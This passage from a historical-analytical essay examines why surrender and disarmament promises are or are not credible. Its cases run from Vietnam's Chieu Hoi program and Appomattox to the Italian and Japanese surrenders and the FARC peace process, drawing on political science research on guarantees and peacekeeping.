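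Defecting also put relatives in danger. Near Can Tho in late 1968, the local Viet Cong sent threatening letters to a defector who had guided allied troops, then entered his village at night and killed his entire family. Defecting was therefore much riskier for a guerrilla whose parents lived under Viet Cong control than for one whose parents had moved to a government town, and Goure lists the family's move among the motives for defecting.

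Goure found that would-be defectors also delayed because they feared mistreatment and reprisals by the South Vietnamese government. The Viet Cong encouraged this fear, sometimes with claims that the allies could disprove. In 1966 they told villagers near Danang that US Marines had tortured and killed a defector named Ngo Van Bay, so an American adviser arranged for him to go back and show himself.

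Other fears were justified. Scott Camil, a former Marine sergeant, testified in 1971 that American troops sometimes ignored the passes and shot people who were trying to surrender. Koch says only that troops in combat could not always follow the program's rules. Some allied soldiers also kept defectors' weapons as trophies and refused to give the defectors the receipts they needed to collect their rewards, and some South Vietnamese officials took part of their allowances. The Viet Cong learned of such treatment and used it as propaganda.

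However many passes the government printed, its promise to defectors held only if the first soldier they met honored it. That soldier had no reputation to protect with future defectors and might well suspect a trap.

### How many defectors were genuine

The US military command defined a defector as someone who had actively taken part in the communist organization and left voluntarily while still able to fight or resist. The official totals included many people who met this definition only loosely or not at all.

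Of the 145,294 people counted from 1967 to 1971, the government classed about 60 percent as military and 29 percent as political. The other 11 percent included porters, draft dodgers and followers. Only 1,108 were soldiers of the North Vietnamese army, which did a growing share of the fighting. Even the military category consisted mainly of low-ranking guerrillas, whose loss mattered less than that of trained regulars.

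Bounties made the count of defectors less reliable. In 1967 two provinces in the Mekong Delta began paying anyone who persuaded a guerrilla to defect, and the government extended the scheme nationwide in November 1968. Payments ranged from 3,000 piastres (about $25) for an ordinary guerrilla to 250,000 (about $2,100) for the commander of a military region. Officials credited the scheme with three quarters of defections in the first half of 1969. But too many of the people who claimed bounties, including some government officials, turned out to have done nothing to persuade the defectors. Staff at the Chieu Hoi centers also offered to split the bounty with people who had come in by themselves. The government ended the scheme that summer, and officials later reclassified some of that year's defectors as refugees or forced laborers.

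Claims for the bounty were hard to check because officials could see that a man had arrived, but only he and his supposed sponsor knew why. The weapons rewards were harder to cheat because officials could count the rifles.

Targets had a similar effect. In March 1969 Raymond Jones, the American who ran the advisory side of the program, told his staff that higher authorities should not set quotas for provinces, because experience had shown such quotas to be "entirely counterproductive." Yet Psywarrior's *The Nguyen Trai PSYOP Campaign* quotes an official newsletter from that June announcing a campaign to obtain 9,000 defectors in three months. In late 1971, when the numbers were falling, the government granted defector status to 2,741 prisoners of war. Without the prisoners counted that month, November's total would have been 793 instead of 3,090.

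Some people were probably counted twice, because the Viet Cong could force a defector back into service after he went home, and he could then defect again. Others were infiltrators. American and South Vietnamese intelligence looked for a large-scale infiltration plan in 1968 and 1969 and found little evidence of one. But in early 1971 the Viet Cong overran 31 militia outposts, up from nine in the same period of 1970, and officials suspected but never proved that false defectors had joined the garrisons. No defector on record went back to the Viet Cong during the Tet Offensive, and many fought to defend the centers.

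Estimates of the share of defectors who were genuine vary widely. Early American advisers believed that about 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 were genuine. The most damaging estimate, usually credited to a 2001 book by the historian Ian Beckett, is that fewer than 17,000 of the roughly 79,000 defectors of 1969 and 1970, or about 22 percent, were genuine. The others supposedly wanted a break before rejoining the Viet Cong, or had never belonged to it and wanted the money.

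Beckett's figure seems too low. The government classed about 45,000 of the defectors as fighters, so the figure would mean that most of even these were impostors or planned to return. Spot checks found that less than 2 percent went back, but the government kept such poor track of defectors that this number deserves little weight. Better evidence comes from a document that allied forces captured, in which a Viet Cong regional headquarters complained in April 1971 that half of the local guerrillas in some districts had joined the enemy. An organization losing mostly impostors would have had no reason to write that to its own cadres. Still, *The War in Numbers* (2025) warns that most statistics from the war are problematic, apart from those on American troop strength and casualties, and nobody can now recover the true total for Chieu Hoi.

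### The offer of careers to senior defectors

Few defectors were high-ranking members of the Viet Cong, and hunger alone was unlikely to make such members defect. Many had risen from peasant families to positions they could never have reached in South Vietnamese society. American advisers concluded that the government had to offer them comparable careers. At American urging, Prime Minister Nguyen Cao Ky announced a policy of national reconciliation in April 1967, promising defectors full political rights and help in finding work that suited their experience, ability and loyalty.

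The Vietnamese cabinet had opposed the policy, fearing that former enemies in government posts would lead to a coalition with the communists. By June 1968 only the ministry that ran Chieu Hoi had shown any interest in carrying out the policy. Other ministries could refuse to hire defectors. For any good government job, defectors also needed the approval of the head of the national police, who was extremely reluctant to give it. The army agreed to let former Viet Cong officers take an examination to determine their new rank, but by the end of 1971 none had volunteered.

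Le Xuan Chuyen, a defector who had been a lieutenant colonel and deputy chief of a Viet Cong division, became director of the national Chieu Hoi center. About 400 defectors held government positions by the end of 1971, and one won a seat in the lower house of parliament. But Robert Komer, who had led the American pacification effort, said the program's results among senior figures were "almost nil."

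The United States had designed the program's promise to defectors, but only its South Vietnamese ally could keep it. American officials could pay for leaflets, rice and cement, but they could not make a Vietnamese colonel accept a former enemy as his equal. The senior guerrillas they most wanted to attract were well placed to see this. A few such defectors would have been very valuable. In April 1968 one named Tran Van Dac revealed plans for a second wave of attacks. Ogden Williams, then the program's American director, credited him with the failure of those attacks and said that this alone justified the program's entire cost that year.

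### Defectors after 1975

North Vietnam conquered the South in April 1975. The government that had made promises to defectors no longer existed, and the side they had deserted was in power. The new authorities sent at least 200,000 to 300,000 people connected with the old government to prison camps for "re-education." Former scouts and members of propaganda teams had reason to fear being sent there too, but there is no reliable count of how many defectors went to the camps or what happened to the rest. Millen says that former Viet Cong had successfully rejoined society before the conquest, but that the long-term results are unknown because the conquest intervened.

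For many defectors, Chieu Hoi was a worse bargain than it had seemed when they accepted it, even if South Vietnamese officials had treated them well. The 1973 peace agreement prohibited reprisals against people who had collaborated with either side, but nobody could enforce that once the South fell.

### Operation Moolah

People who defect after an offer do not necessarily defect because of it. In April 1953, near the end of the Korean War, the American-led United Nations Command offered $50,000 to any pilot who delivered a Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter, and another $50,000 to the first to do so. It called the plan Operation Moolah and dropped leaflets about it over North Korea. Nobody had responded by the armistice in July.

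On September 21, a 21-year-old North Korean lieutenant named No Kum Sok landed a MiG-15 at Kimpo airfield near Seoul. He had wanted to escape for years, and his mother had already reached the South. He had never heard of the reward. For much of the war the MiGs had flown from bases in Manchuria, out of reach of the leaflets. He later said that the sum would have meant little to pilots who did not know what a dollar was worth, and that a job and a home in America would have tempted them more.

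The Americans paid him the $100,000 anyway, which made future offers more believable. But anyone looking only at the dates could have concluded that the leaflets had persuaded him to defect. Chieu Hoi's planners had the same difficulty judging whether leaflets worked, on a much larger scale. Defectors often named the safe-conduct pass as a reason for leaving, but hundreds of millions of leaflets fell every month, so nearly everyone would have seen one, including the people who stayed.

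### Ukraine's "I Want to Live" line

Ukraine has tried to make surrender less dangerous for Russian soldiers by letting them arrange it in advance. In September 2022 it opened "I Want to Live," a telephone line and messaging service for Russian troops. Soldiers who make contact receive instructions on where and how to surrender, and Ukrainian forces have sometimes used a drone to guide them across the front. Ukraine promises them treatment under the Geneva Conventions and lets them choose whether to go home in a prisoner exchange. Less than a week after the service opened, Russia made voluntary surrender punishable by up to ten years in prison. Ukraine says it lists soldiers who surrender through the service as captured, so that they can return without facing that charge.

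By early 2024 the Ukrainian headquarters for prisoners of war, which runs the service, had reported tens of thousands of inquiries but only a little over 200 completed surrenders. The headquarters has an interest in making surrender look common and safe, but the gap between the two figures is plausible. Inquiring is easy, and some inquiries may have come from relatives or from Russian officials testing the service, whereas a soldier who surrenders has to get past his own side's guards and mines.

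Ukraine also pays for equipment, as the Americans did in Korea. It promised Maksim Kuzminov, a Russian pilot, about $500,000, and in August 2023 he flew a military helicopter to Ukraine. He had arranged this with Ukraine's intelligence service, which first helped his family leave Russia. Six months later he was shot dead in Spain, where he had moved despite Ukrainian advice to stay under protection.

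## Surrender terms offered to Lee's army, Italy and Japan

When a general or a government surrenders, there may be nobody left to resist if the victor breaks its promises, whereas a guerrilla who defects leaves behind an army that is still fighting.

### Lee's parole at Appomattox

On April 9, 1865, Robert E. Lee surrendered the Confederacy's main army to Ulysses S. Grant at Appomattox Court House in Virginia. Lee's men were hungry and nearly surrounded. One of his officers suggested that they scatter and fight on as guerrillas, but Lee refused. Surrender was also dangerous for Lee, because the federal government regarded his army as an illegal insurrection and he could be charged with treason (Guelzo, 2019).

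Grant asked the officers for their paroles, promises not to fight again unless the two sides formally exchanged them as prisoners. The army gave up its rifles and artillery, but officers kept their sidearms and horses. In return, each man could go home, "not to be disturbed by United States authority" as long as he kept his parole and obeyed the law, according to the text reproduced by House Divided. Grant recalled in *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant* that he didn't know what his first word would be when he began writing the terms.

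Two months later, a federal grand jury in Norfolk indicted Lee for treason, which carried the death penalty. History News Network reports that the judge, John Underwood, had told the jurors that the Appomattox agreement did not protect Lee. As in the Maxwell case, the dispute was over whether one part of the government could bind another.

Lee wrote to Grant for help. In a note on the letter, printed in *Series I Volume XLVI-III Serial 97* of the war's official records, Grant wrote that the government could not try paroled men for treason while they kept the terms of their parole. He added that other Confederate forces had surrendered on the same terms, so if the government broke those terms, every paroled soldier would feel unsafe and might consider himself free to fight again.

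President Andrew Johnson wanted to try Lee for treason. He demanded to know what right a military commander had to "protect an arch-traitor from the laws," according to Emerging Civil War's *Stacking Arms What Ifs* (2025). Grant answered that Lee would not have surrendered without the promise that he would not be prosecuted. Civil War Profiles' *Grant Protects Lee From Treason Trial* recounts that when Johnson asked when the government could try the men, Grant said "Never," unless they violated their paroles. Grant threatened to resign from the army, and on June 20 the attorney general ordered the prosecution dropped.

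Grant could not legally force Johnson to keep the promise, but he could make breaking it politically damaging by threatening to resign. Johnson would have had to explain to the public why the general who won the war had quit. Lee could hardly have counted on this when he surrendered in April. Lincoln, who had approved the terms, was assassinated within a week of the surrender, so the promise came to depend on Grant's popularity and on a president who had not made it.

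William Sherman, another Union general, promised more than he could deliver. Later that April, he agreed to let Joseph Johnston's Confederate army deposit its weapons in state arsenals and go home. President Johnson's cabinet rejected the agreement unanimously, according to Civil War Months' *The Result was a Disapproval* (2025), and the secretary of war insisted on the terms that Grant had given Lee. Johnston accepted those instead.

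### The demand for unconditional surrender

In January 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met at Casablanca to plan the next stage of World War II. Afterward Roosevelt told reporters that the Allies would require unconditional surrender from Germany, Italy and Japan, according to the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Press Conference*. He referred to "Unconditional Surrender" Grant, the general who earned that nickname in 1862 by refusing to offer terms to a Confederate fort. Roosevelt added that the Allies meant to destroy philosophies "based on conquest," not the countries' populations.

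One purpose of demanding "unconditional surrender" was to reassure Stalin. The Soviet Union was doing most of the fighting against Germany, and its government suspected that Britain and the United States might make a separate peace. According to a record in TimeGhost's *Casablanca Conference*, Roosevelt was especially impressed by how the phrase would affect the Russians.

The Allies also wanted to avoid a repeat of 1918. Germany had asked for an armistice on the basis of President Wilson's Fourteen Points, and many Germans later believed the Versailles treaty had cheated them. Nationalists claimed that politicians had betrayed an undefeated army. An unconditional surrender would leave no promises for the Allies to be accused of breaking and no doubt that Germany had lost.

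The political scientist Dan Reiter gives a more general reason in *How Wars End* (2009). A government that doesn't trust its enemy to keep a settlement may fight on until the enemy can no longer break one. Britain refused to negotiate with Hitler in 1940, even though it was losing, partly because he had already broken so many agreements.

Suppose a settlement is worth 60 to one side, and a second war would bring it losses of 60. Total victory is worth 100, but the losses in achieving it would be 50, leaving a net 50. If there is an even chance that the enemy will break the settlement and start another war, the settlement is worth only 30, so fighting on is better. If the chance is one in ten, the settlement is worth 54, so settling is better. Under Reiter's argument, then, even distrustful states may forgo total victory because the losses would be too great. The United States, for example,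 gave up on conquering North Korea after China intervened.

*Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) models a motive for total victory other than distrust: a strong state may try to crush a weaker one to avoid having to make concessions to it later. The weaker side can't easily tell which motive it faces. A step such as disarming might reassure an opponent that fears betrayal, but it would only help one that wants to crush the weaker side anyway.

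### Italy's attempt to change sides

In July 1943, with Allied armies in Sicily, King Victor Emmanuel III dismissed Mussolini and made Marshal Pietro Badoglio prime minister. The new government wanted to leave the war, but Germany was moving divisions into Italy and could seize Rome.

In early August, Italian diplomats approached the British in Lisbon and Tangier and asked the Allies to rescue Italy from Germany. The Allies replied that Badoglio must surrender unconditionally and would learn the terms afterward. ibiblio's *The QUADRANT Conference and the Quebec Memorandum*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, compares the two sides to people talking to each other in their sleep. One diplomat had memorized the positions of the German forces in Italy and recited them to the British ambassador, but nobody passed them on to Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander planning the invasion.

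Churchill approved the reply but warned his foreign secretary that "harping" on unconditional surrender, with no prospect of mercy, "may well lead to no surrender at all."

Badoglio then sent General Giuseppe Castellano, who traveled under a false name and without written instructions. In Madrid, Castellano told the British ambassador that Italy would surrender unconditionally if it could join the Allies in fighting the Germans. The Allies answered with the Quebec Memorandum, which promised to soften the terms according to how much Italy helped, but did not specify how much they would soften for a given amount of help. Schelling criticized the Marshall Plan's bonus for the same vagueness, and Italy had even less chance of proving afterward that the Allies had given it less than it had earned.

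On August 31, at Cassibile in Sicily, Castellano asked the Allies to land at least 15 divisions north of Rome before announcing the surrender. Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, replied that if the Allies could land 15 divisions, they wouldn't be offering an armistice, according to ibiblio's *The Italian Decision*. Smith did not reveal that the main assault would begin with three divisions at Salerno, far to the south. The Allies badly needed the surrender, and German reinforcements were making the landing riskier every day. Harold Alexander, who commanded the ground forces, later wrote in a dispatch published in The Gazette that "the bluff was not called." Castellano signed on September 3.

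The document Castellano signed, called the short terms, dealt mainly with military matters, such as handing over the fleet and airfields. Under its last clause, political, economic and financial conditions would follow. Smith gave Castellano these long terms only after the signing. They began with a declaration of unconditional surrender, a phrase Castellano had avoided throughout the talks, and he was dismayed. Another Italian envoy had received the long terms in Lisbon but had not shown them to him. According to ibiblio's *The Armistice*, Castellano objected that the Allies' promises of better treatment were too general, so Smith wrote that the extra clauses had "only a relative value" as long as Italy helped to fight Germany.

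Telling Castellano the landing date would have endangered Allied troops, so Smith said only that the landing would come within two weeks. Castellano guessed September 12, and his superiors in Rome treated the guess as fact, but the Allies landed on September 9.

The Allies had also agreed to land an airborne division near Rome, and two American officers secretly entered the city on September 7 to check the arrangements. Giacomo Carboni, who commanded the Italian troops there, told them that he had ammunition for only a few hours of fighting. Around midnight he took them to Badoglio's villa, where Badoglio wrote to Eisenhower that he could no longer announce the armistice. Eisenhower replied that he would broadcast the surrender on schedule and publish the full record if Italy failed to cooperate. ibiblio's *The Renunciation* recounts that 62 planes carrying paratroopers were already in the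 air when the order canceling the landing arrived. Badoglio confirmed the surrender on Rome radio about an hour after Eisenhower's broadcast.

The Germans had been planning for Italy's surrender since the summer. They occupied Rome, disarmed most of the Italian army within days and sent more than 600,000 of its soldiers to camps. The king and Badoglio fled to Brindisi, in the far south, leaving most of their commanders without clear orders.

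Badoglio feared the Germans more than he feared Allied bad faith, so a promise of milder terms could not do much to reassure him, even if the Allies kept it. He needed troops to protect Rome, and the Allies did not have enough to spare.

On September 29, Badoglio signed the long terms aboard a British battleship at Malta. Eisenhower gave him a letter stating that several clauses were already out of date, and that the Allies would not treat Italy's inability to carry out others as bad faith. Two weeks later Italy declared war on Germany, and the Allies recognized it as a co-belligerent, a partner in the fighting but not an ally. The 1947 peace treaty took away Italy's colonies and required it to pay $360 million in reparations, none of it to Britain or the United States. Italy was treated less harshly than the long terms allowed, but the two sides had never agreed on what its help was worth.

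The Allies gained less from Italy's surrender than they had hoped. In a letter quoted in ibiblio's *The Second Capitulation*, Eisenhower complained of getting "little if any practical help" from the Italians. But the Allies did get most of the Italian fleet and two undefended ports, and Italian troops did not help the Germans defend the beaches at Salerno.

### What a beaten side can sell

Even a side that is certain to lose can usually inflict heavy losses on the winner in the last battles. Paul Kecskemeti, a researcher at RAND, built a theory of surrender on this point in *Strategic Surrender*, a 1958 book about the defeats of France, Italy, Germany and Japan. According to Amrine's (1958) review, also titled *Strategic Surrender*, Kecskemeti saw surrender as an agreement to skip the last round of fighting.

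Suppose the last round of fighting would kill 20,000 of the winner's soldiers and 100,000 of the loser's. By surrendering, the loser saves the winner 20,000 lives, and the winner should be willing to grant any concession it values less than those lives. France kept partial sovereignty in 1940 because an armistice spared Germany the time and trouble of finishing the campaign. The German government that followed Hitler had almost nothing left to offer, but it kept fighting in the east while its troops surrendered to the British and Americans. Kecskemeti estimated that 2.5 to 3 million Germans escaped the Soviet advance this way.

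Kecskemeti also thought that unconditional surrender, taken literally, was self-defeating. If the victor refuses to deal with the enemy's leaders and waits for their government to collapse, nobody may be left with the authority to order a surrender. The Allies avoided this in Italy by dealing with the king who had appointed Mussolini. Even at Brindisi, with most of his country under German control, the king headed a government that other Italians recognized as legal. Eisenhower advised keeping it, because otherwise the Allies would have had to find enough staff to run occupied Italy themselves.

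### Japan and the emperor

On July 26, 1945, the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, whose text appears in ibiblio's *Surrender of Japan*. They promised that Japanese soldiers could go home after disarming, that Japan could keep its peaceful industries, and that the occupation would end once the Japanese had freely established a peaceful government. They also promised "stern justice" for war criminals. These were real terms, even though the declaration demanded the "unconditional surrender" of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused.

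The declaration did not mention the emperor, Hirohito. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, had wanted it to say that Japan might keep a constitutional monarchy under its existing dynasty, but the final text left this out. Such a guarantee would have been unpopular in the United States. In a Gallup poll that June, a third of Americans wanted Hirohito executed, and only 7 percent wanted to leave him alone or use him as a figurehead.

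The Japanese government did not accept the declaration. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, the Soviet Union declared war on August 8, and a second atomic bomb hit Nagasaki on August 9. On August 10 Japan accepted the declaration on the understanding that it did not prejudice the emperor's "prerogatives" as "a Sovereign Ruler."

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, replied on August 11 without saying yes or no. He wrote that from the moment of surrender the emperor's authority would be "subject to" the Allied Supreme Commander, and that the Japanese people would freely choose their ultimate form of government. An earlier draft, preserved by the Office of the Historian, required the emperor to sign the surrender himself, but the final version only required him to authorize others to sign it.

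Byrnes had made a concession, though not a guarantee. He rejected the claim that the emperor's powers were untouchable, but his note implied that an emperor would remain after the surrender to give orders to Japan's armies. In Tokyo, the military leaders took the note as a threat to the throne, while the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, thought it good enough. Hirohito sided with Togo, and Japan accepted on August 14. President Truman could then tell Americans that Japan's reply contained "no qualification."

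In September, Truman approved a message to Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander (Truman Library 1945). It stated that relations with Japan "do not rest on a contractual basis" and that MacArthur should not let the Japanese question the extent of his authority. Japan therefore had no right to demand what the Allies had promised in the Potsdam Declaration. But the message ordered MacArthur to give the declaration full effect, because it was part of American policy "stated in good faith."

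MacArthur needed Hirohito's help to disarm and govern Japan. Several million Japanese soldiers were still under arms, many of them overseas, and they laid down their weapons on Hirohito's orders. MacArthur then governed largely through Japanese officials and kept Hirohito out of the war crimes trials. The 1947 constitution made the emperor a symbol of the state without political power. The United States still needed Japan's cooperation after the surrender, which gave it a reason to keep a promise that no court could enforce.

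### Whether an earlier guarantee would have ended the war

Kecskemeti believed that a better surrender policy might have ended the war with Japan much earlier. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Tokyo, urged Truman in May 1945 to say that Japan could keep its dynasty. Stimson later wrote that history might find that the United States had prolonged the war by waiting to state its position. In cables the Americans intercepted in July, Japanese officials also named unconditional surrender as an obstacle to peace. If the United States was going to keep Hirohito anyway, it seems to have withheld an easy concession when making it could have saved the most lives.

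The historian Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), gives the strongest evidence against this view. In July, Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, proposed surrendering on the single condition that the Allies preserve the imperial house. Togo rejected the idea. Japan's leaders hoped the Soviet Union would mediate, and the army planned to make an invasion so bloody that the Americans would offer better terms. Even on August 9, three of the six men who directed the war wanted other terms besides a guarantee for the throne. Japan would disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals, and face little or no occupation. They might have taken an early concession as proof that their strategy was working.

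Amrine, who otherwise admired Kecskemeti's book, thought he had gone too far in claiming that the atomic bombs changed nobody's attitude in Tokyo. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended any hope of mediation. The bombings and the Soviet attack came within three days of each other, so historians can't cleanly separate their effects from the effect of the Allied terms.

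An earlier guarantee would probably have strengthened the officials who wanted peace, but there is only weak evidence that it would have been enough by itself to bring about a surrender before August. The emperor's survival was the easiest of the Japanese conditions to grant. On Reiter's reasoning, the Allies needed to be sure that Japan couldn't start another war, and disarmament and occupation would ensure that with or without an emperor. Allowing the army to disarm itself and keep out foreign troops would have left the Allies relying on Japanese promises.

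### Whether good treatment makes soldiers surrender

Leaflets like those of the Chieu Hoi program are based on the assumption that soldiers surrender more readily if they expect decent treatment. The German soldiers who fled west in 1945 clearly cared who captured them, but surrendering in the west was not always safe. The British, for example, handed surrendered Cossacks over to Stalin.

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argue in *Democracies at War* (2002) that soldiers surrender more readily to democracies because they expect to be treated better. Geoffrey Wallace's *Life and Death in Captivity* (2015), which uses data on wars between states from 1898 to 2003, supports the premise that democracies treat prisoners better. It is much harder to test whether enemy soldiers know this and act on it, because soldiers surrender in large numbers mainly when they are losing.

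The Eastern Front shows how hard it is to tell whether harsh treatment of prisoners deters surrender. About 3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers whom Germany captured died in captivity. Germany took roughly 3.3 million Soviet prisoners in 1941 but fewer than 600,000 in 1943, by which time Soviet soldiers had good reason to know how deadly captivity was. However, the Red Army had also stopped being encircled and started to win, which could explain the drop too.

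The historian Niall Ferguson (2004) reports that in the Pacific the Allies took about one Japanese prisoner for every hundred Japanese dead in late 1944, and one for every seven by July 1945. Between those dates, Allied commanders pressed their troops to accept surrenders and encouraged the Japanese to offer them. Part of the change must have come from hunger and hopelessness, but the commanders also had a real obstacle to remove, since many Allied soldiers killed men who tried to surrender. Ferguson cites a 1943 intelligence report that only a promise of ice cream and three days' leave would persuade American troops not to kill surrendering Japanese.

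Todd Lehmann and Yuri Zhukov (2019) studied conventional battles in all wars between states from 1939 to 2011 and found that soldiers were more likely to surrender if others in their army had recently done so. Lehmann and Zhukov explain this mainly by trust among comrades, since a soldier who expects the rest of his unit to give up has little reason to keep fighting.

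## Disarming guerrillas in Colombia and Northern Ireland

Lee, Italy and Japan surrendered because they had lost or were about to lose. Many guerrilla movements that negotiate could go on fighting for years, and their weapons are the main reason a government bargains with them. Disarming therefore exposes them to a severe form of the commitment problem.

Guerrillas who hand in their weapons in stages can still be attacked once they have given up enough of them. Suppose a government would gain 10 by crushing a guerrilla army with 10,000 rifles, but would lose 2 for every 1,000 rifles the guerrillas still held when it attacked. At first it would lose 20 by attacking, so it keeps its word. After four deliveries of 1,000 rifles, it would still lose 12. After the fifth, the loss would equal the gain, and after the sixth, the government would come out ahead by attacking. The guerrillas can work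 this out too, so they stop halfway or never start. An outside guarantor can change this. If a foreign power would impose a loss of 12 on the government for attacking, the guerrillas are safe even with no rifles.

### Guarantors, peacekeepers and shared power

Walter (1997) argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that this problem explains why civil wars so rarely end in a negotiated peace. After a war between states, each army can go home and guard its own border, but the two sides in a civil war have to live under one government with one army, so at least one must disband its forces. They can postpone disarmament or take turns, but eventually one side has to give up its ability to defend itself.

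Robert Mugabe, who led one of the guerrilla movements fighting white rule in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), said he would rather have the guerrillas control the army and his enemy Ian Smith hold every seat in parliament than the reverse. His side signed a settlement in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops. The troops stayed at the camps where the guerrillas assembled. Many of these camps were near a border so that the guerrillas could flee if they had to.

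Walter examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if it stopped the war for at least five years, and defined a guarantee as any promise by an outside power to protect the two sides while they carried out the agreement.

| | Successful settlement | Decisive victory |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, with an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Talks, without a guarantee | 2 | 9 |
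| No serious talks | 0 | 24 |

The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter thinks they fit her theory, because neither side in those wars had an organized army of its own to disband. Ethnic hatred made no measurable difference to whether a war ended in a settlement, though people often blame it for endless civil wars.

The record of six successes in six attempts overstates how well outside guarantees work. One of the six is Lebanon in 1976, where Syria sent a large force but fighting continued on and off until 1990. Outside powers may also offer guarantees only when they expect the peace to hold anyway. Walter tested for this by looking only at the 17 wars with serious talks, and the link between guarantees and success remained strong. She also points to Uganda, where the two sides had settled the main political and military questions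 in 1985. Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and the agreement collapsed. But the two countries may have declined because they saw that it was about to collapse.

In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna addressed the same objection with more data, studying 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars. War resumed in 42 percent of those without peacekeepers and 39 percent of those with them. This small difference is misleading because peacekeepers mostly went where peace was less likely to last. They rarely went to countries where one side had won outright, which is where peace is most stable, and they were no more likely to go where the two sides had signed a formal treaty.

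After allowing for this and other differences, such as the number of deaths and the country's level of development, Fortna estimated that peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by almost 70 percent in the decade after 1989. The estimate is based on only about 50 cases and doesn't account for unmeasured factors, such as how much the leaders wanted peace. Still, it suggests that choosing easy cases doesn't explain the success of peacekeeping.

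Walter and Fortna disagree about what kind of outsider is needed. Walter concluded that peacekeepers help only if someone has promised to use force. In Fortna's data, missions of unarmed observers did at least as well as heavily armed ones, though there were only seven observer missions after the Cold War. Observers can tell each side that the other is keeping its word and make cheating public, but they can't stop an attack.

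Power-sharing gives the weaker side some means of defending itself after it disarms. *Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2003) examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. The agreements could share or divide political, territorial, military and economic power, and peace tended to last longer when they covered more of these. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) examined 16 agreements that shared or divided military power, and found that peace was more likely to last if the parties carried out those terms completely.

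The direction of causation is also uncertain here. Enemies who already trust each other somewhat will find it easier to share an army, and the parties to a peace that is failing for other reasons will not carry out its terms. Walter noticed that guarantees and power-sharing could partly substitute for each other. In Sudan in 1972, the only guarantee was a promise from the Ethiopian emperor, but the agreement gave the south its own regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, the political terms were limited, but 14,000 American troops supported them. The Sudanese settlement passed Walter's five-year test but broke down after eleven years.

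### The killing of the Unión Patriótica

The FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army, had been fighting the Colombian government for two decades when it agreed to a ceasefire with President Belisario Betancur in March 1984. The agreement gave the guerrillas a way to enter legal politics, and in 1985 the FARC and its allies founded the Unión Patriótica (UP), or Patriotic Union. The party attracted many people who had never been guerrillas. In 1986 its presidential candidate, Jaime Pardo Leal, won about 4.5 percent of the vote, a record for the Colombian left at the time, and the party won seats in Congress and on hundreds of local councils.

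Paramilitary groups, drug traffickers and members of the security forces then began killing the party's members. Gunmen murdered Pardo Leal in October 1987 and its next presidential candidate, Bernardo Jaramillo, in March 1990. Colombia's National Center for Historical Memory has documented more than 4,000 people murdered, kidnapped or forcibly disappeared by 2002. The special court that Colombia created under its later peace agreement counted 5,733 people killed or disappeared between 1984 and 2016. In 2022 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held the Colombian state responsible because its agents had taken part in the violence and its authorities had tolerated it.

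The FARC kept its rifles throughout the ceasefire, which had largely broken down by 1987, and it went back to full-scale war. The rifles did not protect the party's town councilors and may even have put them in more danger, because the party's enemies could call it the public face of an army that was still fighting. Betancur may well have meant his promise, but he did not control everyone who could break it. South Vietnam had the same problem with its safe-conduct passes, because whether a pass was honored depended on which soldier the defector met first.

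Another Colombian guerrilla group, the M-19, handed in its weapons in March 1990, while the killings continued. Seven weeks later an assassin shot its leader, Carlos Pizarro, aboard an airliner during his presidential campaign. The group stuck to the agreement anyway, and that December its party won 19 of the 70 elected seats in the assembly that wrote a new constitution. The M-19 had fewer than a thousand fighters and was losing the war, so it had less to gain by holding out than the FARC did. It also got a real share of political power almost at once.

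### The FARC's disarmament

The FARC returned to negotiations in Havana in 2012, and the fate of the UP shaped its demands. Cuba and Norway were guarantors, though neither promised to send troops. Colombian voters narrowly rejected the first agreement in a referendum in October 2016, so the two sides revised it, and Congress approved the new version at the end of November.

The agreement divided the exchange into steps. Congress passed an amnesty law in December, before the FARC had given up any weapons. About 7,000 fighters then gathered in 26 rural camps, while government forces stayed at a distance. The fighters were originally due to hand over 30 percent of their personal weapons within 90 days, another 30 percent within 120, and the rest within 150. Many of the camps were unfinished when the fighters arrived, and the schedule slipped by several weeks.

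The FARC's fighters gave their weapons to the United Nations, which locked them in containers. The UN also led a monitoring team that included both government and FARC members, so each side could see what the other was doing. By September 2017 the unarmed UN observers had collected 8,994 weapons, about 1.8 million rounds of ammunition and more than 38 tonnes of explosives, some of it from caches. That was more than one weapon for each fighter in the camps. Nobody outside the FARC knew how many weapons it had started with, so the UN could certify what it had received but not that the FARC had handed over everything.

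The government accredited more than 13,000 people as former FARC members, including militia members and prisoners. Each person could receive 90 percent of the minimum wage, about $220 a month, for two years, and the government later extended the payments. Each could also get a grant of around $2,700 to start a business. The state's protection agency set up a special unit in which former guerrillas worked as bodyguards for their own leaders, who would have found it hard to trust guards chosen by their old enemies.

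The FARC's new party was guaranteed five seats in the Senate and five in the lower house for two terms, the last of which ended in July 2026. It needed the guarantee, because in 2018 it won about 0.5 percent of the vote or less for each chamber. Colombia's Constitutional Court also ruled that the next three governments had to respect the peace agreement. Iván Duque, who had campaigned against many of the agreement's terms, won the presidency in 2018, but the party kept its seats throughout his term.

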